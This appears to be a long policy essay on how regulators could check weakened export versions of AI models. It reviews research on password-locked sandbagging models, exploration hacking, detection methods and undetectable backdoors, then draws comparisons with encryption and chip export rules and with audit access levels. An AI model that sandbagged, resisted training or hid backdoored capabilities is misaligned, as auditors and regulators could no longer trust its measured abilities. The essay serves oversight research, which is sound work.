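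Both problems could arise with exploits. Few testers could write worked examples at the level of a model like Mythos 5. Greenblatt's team also didn't try to simulate a developer who deliberately hides a capability from auditors and adds defences against fine-tuning.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and others, compared several ways of bringing out hidden skills: fine-tuning, prompts containing worked examples, training against refusal, and steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Circuit breaking had made some of the models harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues report that fine-tuning still worked on those models but steering did not. *Exploration Hacking* summarises the paper as finding that fine-tuning generally worked better than the other methods.

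### Two teams and five models

In these experiments the testers knew that the model was hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a game in which the testers didn't know whether a model was hiding anything.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. A blue team of similar size received the weights and test scores, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It also had a small Llama model that it knew to be honest, for comparison. The blue team first spent 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune them. Its judgment of a model counted as correct if it put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

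| Model | What it really was | Blue team's suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small Llama model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

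The blue team got one model right in the first round and two in the second, which is worse than guessing. The one model it would have been confident to release after the first round was Cedar, a sandbagger. (The percentages probably exaggerate how sure the team was, since the rules rewarded confidence.)

Oak is the closest of the five models to a dishonest export variant, because it hid its skill at hacking but kept its other abilities. The blue team suspected Oak at first, partly because some prompts had raised its hacking score by eight points. The team then trained Oak on examples from other tasks, saw no improvement in hacking, and wrongly cleared it. The team had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did that training after the game, a single worked example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

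A checker can't rely on harmless training tasks to bring out a dangerous skill. Training on one task unlocked most of the others in Cedar, which hid its ability broadly, but not in Oak. This is a problem in biology, because a convincing test would need worked examples that a government would prefer that no one write.

### Which methods of detection worked?

Reading the models' answers misled the blue team. One AI assistant thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test was suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew looked suspicious because its mistakes seemed too basic for a model of its apparent size.

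Changing the prompt misled the team even more. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including deliberately irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. Many prompts raised the honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's, so the team could not tell whether a higher score came from a hidden skill or an ordinary improvement.

Activation probes, like the one that screens Fable 5's traffic, were the best method in the first round. Probes trained to recognise deception gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings. Later work supports the team's caution. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes flagged 99% of examples from small models that had been harmlessly fine-tuned. Many honest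 export variants would also be fine-tuned, so probes could wrongly flag them. The paper also warns that a detector that catches one fixed model may miss a version adapted to evade it.

Another idea was to add random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever made the model underperform. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that this reliably distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones, because noise could raise the sandbagging models' scores. When Taylor's team tried it after the game, the best score at any noise level averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where it didn't, which is too small a difference to support an accusation.

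Fine-tuning on one correct example of the task under test worked best, recovering the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. Training the models to stop refusing, the first step in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, recovered none of it.

### False alarms on honest models

The same fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team convinced that it was sandbagging. The small comparison model gained ten points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in its example.

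These false alarms matter much less for a budget claim than for deciding whether the seller lied. If one worked example makes an honest variant ten points better at writing exploits, a buyer with that example gets the same ten points. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain from training overstated how much capability was hidden, but a regulator worried about buyers should still use the 35-point figure. The tester must still check that the model isn't just repeating its example, as it could at noughts and crosses.

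Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend that developers skip trying to detect sandbagging and use this kind of training to remove it before they measure a capability.

The game left out the kind of honest model that an export regulator would see most often. The red team could not submit an honest model that had lost more than five points on any test, because nobody had a reliable way to verify that such a loss was real. An honest export variant would have lost far more than that in the restricted subject, so the game provides no estimate of how often a checker would wrongly accuse the variant's seller of hiding a capability.

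The exercise was also small, with one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. The researchers trained the models directly to sandbag, which may have made the sandbagging easier to undo than if the models had developed it on their own. All the tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the laboratory advice that a biology regulator would worry about.

### When rewards alone don't bring the skill out

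*Exploration Hacking* (2026) shows a weakness in tests that rely on reinforcement learning. It describes a simplified version of OpenAI's biology test, in which a model answers WMDP questions with a search tool and training rewards correct answers. An ordinary model improved during this training, but a locked model got worse even though it was using the search tool more.

Ten training steps on worked examples raised the locked model's biology score from 80% to 98%, the same score the ordinary model had reached through rewards. In a programming experiment, the most firmly locked model also resisted training with rewards, but about 100 steps on correct answers from a smaller model restored its full ability. This suggests that a tester can sometimes use examples from a source less capable than the model under test, provided that someone can pick out the good answers.

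Other AI models could also tell these sandbagging models from genuinely weak ones, even when shown only the final answers. The researchers found this encouraging but expected it, since their models had learned to reason openly about underperforming. They called for tests on stealthier models.

None of this casts doubt on OpenAI's result for gpt-oss, since there is no sign that the model resisted training. But a regulator who applied the same method to an unfamiliar developer's model could get a falsely low score, and should train the model on worked examples as well as with rewards. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that combining the two can bring out hidden ability even when the supervisor is weaker than the model. The tasks were short, though, and according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing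 dumb during safety evaluations*, the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use.

### A backdoor that nobody can detect

All these experiments used hidden skills that the researchers already knew how to reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest developer can hide something no tester would find, at least in some settings and if certain assumptions from cryptography hold.

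In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier, a model that answers yes or no to loan applications. The classifier works well in every test, but it contains a backdoor. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance the last few digits of the requested sum.

Write h for a classifier from honest training and h̃ for the one with the backdoor, with yes as +1 and no as −1. For any application x, someone with the key can quickly compute a very similar application x′ such that

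h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

The first theorem covers testers who can only submit inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. If it holds, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and a tester without the key can't find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.

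The second result is stronger because it covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it is much narrower because it applies only to two particular ways of training networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of computation between input and output). For the first method, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. New encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem. For the second method, the proof assumes that a certain faint pattern is hard to find in random-looking data. Fine-tuning a copy and then testing it is an efficient algorithm, so it wouldn't expose the backdoor in these cases either.

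### What the theorem rules out for an export variant

In an exported model, the key would unlock a hidden capability instead of reversing a loan decision. The theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to concern regulators. If a seller can hide a trigger that testers can't find by questioning the model, they can't rule out the capability by asking more questions.

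If the assumptions hold, the theorem also rules out any general method of certifying a model from its weights alone, because no method can work on the small networks in the second result.

A method that works only for large language models could still exist. Reversing one decision takes only a very small hidden mechanism, while writing exploits is a broad skill that probably occupies a large part of a network, and a few examples restored the skills of the locked models described earlier. Inspecting the weights is therefore still worthwhile, though current methods provide little more than grounds for suspicion. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether AI models could find tampering by reading a small language model's weights without running it. In all ten runs, OpenAI's Astra flagged a model poisoned during training, and in seven it flagged one poisoned by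 later fine-tuning. No AI model found the trigger or described what it did.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on hiding a backdoor that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger it. A tester with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and reconstruct the rule that recognises triggers. This would help against an outsider who had slipped bad data into an honest seller's training set, if the tester could collect enough examples. But the proof doesn't cover a dishonest seller who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

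### Retraining the model, or watching the training

Retraining a model might destroy a backdoor that the tester can't find, but it can also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent. A tester would notice, because such a network couldn't learn anything else through gradient descent either. Any fine-tuning test should therefore include a harmless new skill as a control. If the model can't learn that skill, its failure to learn exploit-writing is no evidence of safety.

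The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could both survive retraining and stay hidden from someone with the weights. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. The methods depend on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, and exploit-writing has no obvious regularity of that kind.

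The inspector could instead oversee the training. In principle, the seller could give the inspector a mathematical proof that it had run an agreed training program on agreed data. But training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, and the backdoors in the second result require tampering only with these numbers. The inspector would have to supply them, demand proof that the seller drew them fairly, or have several independent parties generate them together. Proving that the training was run as agreed also takes considerably more computing than the training itself, which is probably too much for a large model today. Such proofs work best when the buyer has chosen the training method and is only renting computers, but the seller of an export variant usually chooses the method.

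*ServeGuard* (2026) applies the same reasoning to regulators who vet weights. It argues for building a safety property into a model and proving that the developer followed the procedure for doing so, because regulators who search the finished weights may have nothing definite to look for.

### What the seller should have to prove

If a skilled team with the weights and good worked examples can't bring out a capability hidden behind a password, a buyer with a similar budget who doesn't know the password probably can't either, even if the seller lied. The lie becomes dangerous when someone tells the buyer the password. Stealing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would mean copying terabytes, but one employee could send a password in a text message.

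A regulator has to judge whether the seller, or anyone working for it, might help the buyer. If such help seems very unlikely, a thorough fine-tuning test can support a budget claim without any proof of the seller's honesty. The tests need to train the model on the dangerous task itself, using good examples as well as rewards. Prompting alone is not enough, which is why *Seamless Deception* (2026) calls for auditors to receive the weights.

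If collusion is a serious possibility, the regulator should assume that the variant can do whatever the full model can until the seller proves otherwise. Failed attacks can't prove that the variant lacks a capability, so the seller would need evidence of how it made the variant, such as the training records a developer could keep when filtering out dangerous material. The inspector, not the seller, would have to choose which parts to check and repeat.

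The tester also has reason to doubt the seller's comparison models. Hurtado's check for missing refusals relies on a signed original, but a signature from a dishonest seller proves only who supplied the file. Hurtado suggests a secure record of the model's history as an alternative, which would be more useful if it came from hardware the seller didn't control.

With hosted access, the seller could pass the inspection with one model and serve another. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes providers substituting a cheaper model. A dishonest exporter would instead give a favoured customer the full model, and the inspector, testing through a separate account, would see nothing unusual.

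## Weakened export versions of encryption and computer chips

The US government has approved weakened products for export before. In the 1990s it let companies sell encryption software abroad if the keys were short enough, and since 2022 it has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China if they were slow enough. Inspectors could check those limits by measuring one or two quantities, without guessing how skilled the buyer was.

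### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Someone without the key can try every possible value. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many.

US officials classed strong encryption as a munition, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Mass-market software could get quick export approval if it encrypted messages with keys of no more than 40 bits. For RSA, which programs used to exchange those keys, the limit was 512 bits. RSA needs longer keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is faster than trying every possible key. Forty-bit keys were weak even then. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez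 recovered one from a Netscape browser session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

The Commerce Department took over regulating most encryption exports at the end of 1996. For its fast review, a company phoned for a test message and a key, ran them through its product and sent back the scrambled result. A given cipher, message and key produce only one correct result. The rules also barred products from encrypting the same data twice and from letting users or other programs change the encryption or lengthen the key.

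An encryption product's key length was easy to verify because it was part of the design, and the amount of computing needed to try every key could be calculated from it. The product also had to exchange messages with other companies' software, so it had to use a published cipher and openly identify which one. A seller could still have hidden a stronger mode behind a password, and a test message wouldn't have exposed it.

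Netscape's later export browsers contained 128-bit encryption but switched it on only for approved sites such as banks. Buyers could restore the suppressed capability with a free program called Fortify for Netscape, which edited the browser's table of permitted ciphers to make full-strength encryption available everywhere.

### A key that the US government could partly read

Lotus, which made the email and document program Notes, wanted to give foreign customers better protection than 40 bits. It announced a compromise on 17 January 1996, according to a newsletter that Edwards (1996), in *Lotus key breaking?*, quoted on the Cypherpunks mailing list. Lotus described the method in a statement that another message on the list, *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), reproduced:

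1. Notes chooses a random 64-bit key for the data.
2. The International Edition encrypts 24 of those bits under a public RSA key supplied by the US government.
3. It attaches the result to the encrypted data as a "Workfactor Reduction Field".

The NSA held the matching private key, according to a description of Notes that Cordian (1998) posted. It could therefore read the 24 bits and search for only the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64. This made the NSA's search about 17 million (2^24) times smaller. The North American edition had no such field.

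A reviewer with the private key could check this exactly by decrypting the field and comparing the result with a known key. But the protection against everyone else depended on more than key length. A reply on the list (1996) asked whether Lotus had padded the 24 bits with random data before encrypting them. Without padding, anyone could encrypt all 17 million possible values with the public key, see which one matched the field, and then have only 40 bits left to search, like the NSA. Critics also pointed out that every copy relied on the same government key, so anyone who stole its private half would have gained the NSA's advantage against every copy.

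### Weak keys that outlived the rules

The United States had lifted most of these limits by January 2000, but programmers left the weak ciphers in their software. Security Innovation's *FREAK Encryption Vulnerability Exposes Secure Communications* (2015) lists older versions of OpenSSL and Microsoft's and Apple's encryption libraries among the software that still had them 15 years later.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for an export-grade key. If the website still supports such keys, it sends a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it asked for a stronger one, but the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) warned that some software accepted it. If the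 browser accepts the key, the attacker can factor it and then read or change the traffic.

When the flaw was disclosed, 26% of all servers for encrypted websites were vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek. *FREAK*, the researchers' report, says that factoring a key took 7 to 11 hours on rented Amazon computers and cost about $70 to $100. That would be too slow to intercept a single visit, but servers often kept the same export key for days. The researchers factored several keys from the NSA's public website.

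Later that year Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described a similar attack, Logjam, on another way of agreeing keys, called Diffie–Hellman. The server picks a secret number a and sends

A = g^a mod p

where g and the large prime p are public, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Whoever can work out a from A can compute the session's key. Most of that work depends only on p, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. The team spent a week on calculations for a prime of that size, after which each new key took about a minute.

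By 2015, breaking a 512-bit key had become far cheaper than it was when the government approved that length. The first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA key, in 1999, had taken hundreds of computers and about seven months. A certificate that states the cost of attacking an export variant would go out of date in the same way, so it would need an expiry date. Logjam also shows that later attacks can take much less work than the first. The same is true of attacks on delivered weights once one team shares a retrained copy.

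### Chips built to fit the rule

The chip rules of October 2022 controlled a chip if it crossed two thresholds. One was for how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was for computing speed, a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. Because a chip had to cross both thresholds, Nvidia could make a legal version by slowing only the links. The table uses its published specifications:

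| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 genuinely met the export limits, but they calculated as fast as the chips they replaced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. It dropped link speed as a criterion and used total processing performance (TPP), along with TPP per square millimetre of chip so that buyers couldn't get around the limit with many small chips.

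Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory. It is therefore slow at training models but good at running them, since a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. Each version of the rule was easy to check but left out a quantity that mattered to the buyer.

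Policy then shifted from weakened chips to older chips with their full performance. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they are already on sale in the United States.

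The January rule also requires an independent American laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It samples each batch and confirms that computing speed, memory speed, memory size and link speed are no higher than the application states. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since the chip's launch.

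A limit on each chip's performance doesn't limit what a buyer can do with thousands of chips. The January rule therefore caps the total computing power of each chip model exported to China at half of what US customers have received from the same model. A rule issued in November 2026 covers data centres anywhere that rent computing to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement starts at a combined TPP of 12,000,000 (about 760 H200s).

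Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China have stalled. Washington approved 10 Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

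### Limits in hardware and limits in software

Testing a chip's speed has the same problem as testing a model, because the chip might be able to go faster than it does in the test. The 2022 rule addressed this by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted link speed. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

A manufacturer can build a limit into a chip's hardware by leaving circuits out of the design or permanently disconnecting them at the factory. The buyer would then need a chip plant, or at least very delicate repairs, to undo it. Limits set in software are much easier to undo, as Nvidia found with its consumer graphics cards.

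In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Nvidia said users couldn't remove the limiter because the chip, its built-in firmware and the driver (the software that runs the card) checked one another. Within about three weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver that disabled the limiter.

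Nvidia put a revised mining limiter on more cards starting in May 2021. By August, mining programs had reached about 70% of full speed on those cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Defeating the revised limiter completely took a year, and the people working on it were motivated only by mining income.

An export variant trained to refuse dangerous requests resembles those graphics cards, because the capability is still there and the limit depends on recognising a forbidden use. Deleting a module from the weights before delivery is closer to leaving a circuit out of a chip, provided that the knowledge was in that module. The comparison is imperfect because a buyer can train the model to replace what the seller deleted, but can't add the missing circuit to a chip.

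### What could a regulator measure in a model?

Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, and a buyer can increase it only by paying for more. But a limit on compute, like the one in the 2025 rule on model weights, can't distinguish an export variant from the full model. A score on a dangerous-capability test can tell them apart, but the buyer may be able to raise that score cheaply, and nobody knows in advance how much that would cost.

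The best candidate for a measure comparable to key length is the least money, data and training known to restore the capability to a stated level. Like key length, it can show how much work a limit adds. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, RMU raised the number of training steps needed at the highest learning rate from 10 to 23, equivalent to adding a little over one bit to a key. Lotus gave the NSA 24 bits of each export key, which any other attacker had to work out. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models resisted retraining for much longer, but the computing for the attack they withstood cost about $50, less than the FREAK researchers spent to break most of their export keys.

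The effort needed to relearn a capability is much less dependable than key length, though. The time needed to try every 40-bit key follows from the number of keys. Nobody has a formula for the effort needed to retrain a model, so testers can only try attacks, and a successful attack shows only that relearning takes no more effort than that attack did. The true figure may be far less. RSA has a similar weakness, since someone may always find a faster way to factor, but mathematicians had worked on factoring for centuries before anyone relied on its difficulty. A designer who wants a larger margin can also lengthen the key, whereas AI developers have no reliable way to make a capability harder to relearn.

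A regulator that used relearning cost should also expect sellers to design for the test, as Nvidia legally did with the A800 and H20. If the regulator published the exact attacks it would use, a seller could build a variant that withstood those attacks but few others. To make this harder, the regulator could publish the budget and the pass mark but keep some of the attacks secret until the seller had submitted the weights.

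## What access an outside checker needs

A regulator can keep some attacks secret until it has the model's weights, but this requires the seller to submit them. Outside testers of closed models usually get much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers can often only prompt the model, and often have days rather than weeks to do it. The safety lab Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

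### What each kind of access would catch

| What the checker gets | A false claim it would catch | A false claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | "It refuses to write exploits", when a reworded request gets one | "The skill is gone", when a little training brings it back |
| Fine-tuning on the seller's service | "The skill is gone", when one worked example restores it | "It resists 500 training steps", when the service allows only slow training |
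| The variant's weights | "It resists 500 training steps", when faster training restores the skill in 60 | "We never trained it on virology papers", when the seller did and hid the result well |
| The full model beside the variant | "We made a deep cut", when the two models score almost the same | "This is our full model", when the seller has supplied a weaker one |
| Training records | "We left the virology papers out", when a search of the training text finds them | "Teaching it would cost a buyer millions", when a cheap training run would do |

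The second row matters because a seller who runs the training also controls the settings. A service that offered only a low learning rate would have made the TAR defence look robust. The checker also couldn't rescale the weights or add layers, changes that weakened two other defences.

Access to the full model has two less obvious uses. First, the checker can run the exploit test on the full model. If it fails too, the variant's failure is no evidence that the variant lacks the capability. Second, the checker can use the full model to write the worked examples that bring out a skill hidden in the variant.

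The checker should at least be able to do everything the buyer will be able to do. For a hosted service without fine-tuning, prompting may be enough, provided the checker trusts the seller to serve everyone the same model. If the buyer will receive the weights, the checker needs them too, and the seller can hardly argue that they are too secret to share when it is about to give them to a foreign buyer. The seller can still make that argument about the full model and the training records, because the buyer never gets those.

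### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale applies to a whole company rather than one model. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the last two assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
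|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors prompt several versions of the model, with the safety classifiers on and off. They read a few internal documents and otherwise largely take the company's word. Such an audit would catch a variant that writes exploits in standard tests, but it would miss a capability that takes skill to bring out or has been deliberately concealed.

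AAL-2 gives auditors some access to the model's internals, samples of the training logs and part of the training data, and lets them remove every safeguard. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. This should let them catch careless work and selectively reported results, but they still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

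At AAL-3, auditors get the weights of every model, the training data and detailed records of how the company used its computers. They can examine anything and interview anyone relevant over several years. Several audit firms take part, and someone other than the company pays them. This should expose most concealment, including a large secret training run. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on the audit when the stakes were very high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring or the hardware.

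AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded company that is trying to deceive its auditors. It requires logs that reveal any tampering, hardware that can prove what it is running, and laboratories that take sample chips apart. It also requires unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and several independently chosen teams that share no tools or suppliers. It is modeled on arms control, and one suggested use is checking an agreement between the United States and China. It could still miss an entirely new method of evasion.

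By this scale, nobody can yet certify an export variant if the seller may be colluding with the buyer. AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume good faith, and in January Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 infeasible.

If the seller is honest, an export check needs less than the scale requires, because the scale reserves full access to the weights for AAL-3, which also involves years of oversight. A regulator approving one file for one buyer could instead ask for the weights for a few weeks of testing, which would provide a lot of information about the file but little about the company.

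Two of their other proposals would suit exports without changes. A certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when any of them changes. And if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what was withheld.

### Separating access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues grade something narrower, the access that an outside tester gets when looking for dangerous capabilities. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate questions, then combine them into three levels:

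- AL1 allows prompting, including of a version without refusal training, and lets the tester switch the classifiers off. The developer lists the topics and sources it left out of the training data. The tester gets at least 20 business days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning on any data the tester chooses, and shows the probabilities behind the model's answers. The developer also describes its own tests in detail.
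- AL3 adds full access to the model's activations and gradients, and training towards any goal the tester sets. The developer gives a detailed breakdown of the training data and hands over full reports of its own tests. The tester gets more than 20 business days.

The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the code and AL2 is the state of the art. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's full access to a closed model, and no leading developer appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

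AL1 access is not enough when the buyer receives the model's weights. A checker with AL1 access would pass Version B, the Danish model that became fluent after an afternoon of training, because checkers can fine-tune a model only at AL2 and above. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when users will be able to modify the model. If the seller made the variant by filtering its training data, even AL2 is not enough, because the checker would see only a list of excluded topics. To test the seller's claim, a checker would need controlled searches of the training data, which are part of the fullest disclosure Charnock and colleagues describe.

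It therefore helps that the scheme separates the three questions, because a regulator could then demand AL3 for the training data and AL2 for everything else. But more of one kind of access doesn't make up for too little of another. A backdoor, for example, is very hard to find by prompting, even for a tester who has the whole dataset.

### Keeping the seller's secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A tester who sees the model's output probabilities can work out parts of its design. A tester given a version that doesn't refuse requests could use it for a cyberattack. Testers who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another.

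Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already handle such risks. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while testers work through an interface that lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internals. Very sensitive work can happen on site, with temporary accounts that record everything the tester does. Nondisclosure agreements cover what testers learn. Charnock and colleagues admit that these arrangements take staff time, and suggest that the developer appoint one person to deal with the testers.

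This is convincing for ordinary commercial secrets, but less so when the checker suspects the seller, because a seller who runs the interface can also watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company cannot observe or influence. The nondisclosure agreement should also let the checker publish a verdict without the seller's approval. METR needed such approval for its gpt-oss review.

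### Is the delivered file the tested file?

A checker can identify a file with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common version, gives 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The test is simply

H(delivered file) = H(tested file)

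where H is the hash. It should cover everything that affects the model's answers, including the settings and any software that comes with the weights. If the seller rounds the weights so that the model runs on cheaper chips, that makes a different file, which needs its own hash and its own test.

An honest buyer can compare the hash of the file it receives with the hash of the file the checker tested. A buyer colluding with the seller won't report a mismatch, so in that case the checker should send the file instead of the seller. The seller could still send something else separately, such as the module it deleted to make the variant.

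A digital signature adds proof of who approved the file. The checker signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A signed build also includes a signed record of the inputs and outputs of each step that produced the file. The checker can repeat some of those steps exactly, such as deleting a module from the full model. That deletion should always produce the same file, so a matching hash proves that the variant is the full model minus that module. Training is harder to repeat exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

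With hosted access, the buyer gets no file to hash. AAL-2 auditors would instead build a statistical signature of the model they tested, and compare it with the answers customers get. Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence:

1. The checker sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server's chip hashes the software it has loaded, including the program that loads the weights.
3. The chip signs that hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
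4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The random number stops the seller from replaying an old answer. The loading program also has to reject any weights with the wrong hash, or the seller could run approved software with the full model.

Attestation proves what one machine is running, but a dishonest seller could send a favoured customer's requests to a different machine. AAL-4 therefore requires checks on all relevant hardware.

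### Selling the model in a sealed machine

The same technology could let a seller deliver the weights without letting the buyer read them. The seller encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key only to a chip that has proved it is running the approved software. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, and the buyer sees only the model's outputs.

If the seal holds, the buyer can't remove the refusals, bypass a classifier inside the sealed software or fine-tune the model without permission. A product like Fable 5 could then run in a foreign buyer's building. But the seller couldn't see the buyer's requests unless the machine sent them back. The buyer could try jailbreaks for months without anyone noticing, and could train a student model on the answers.

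The seal also has known weaknesses. The buyer has the machine and can attack it for as long as it likes. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips by measuring their timing or power use, disturbing their power supply, or tapping the connections to memory. Manufacturers often don't promise that their chips will withstand physical tampering. A bug in the chip's built-in software can open the seal without any tampering, and a stolen chip key could let an ordinary computer pose as a sealed one. The manufacturer can fix the bug or cancel the key, but nobody can take back weights that have leaked from even one machine.

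Testers have also begun to use protected chips to let an outsider evaluate a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

A seal would probably stop a hospital or an ordinary company. I wouldn't rely on it against an intelligence service, so the model inside should be a variant the regulator could tolerate losing.

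### Watching what customers train

If the seller hosts customers' fine-tuning, checks have to continue after the sale, since each tuned copy is a new model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditor that is itself an AI model. It can read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write code and run a set of 330 harmful requests. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

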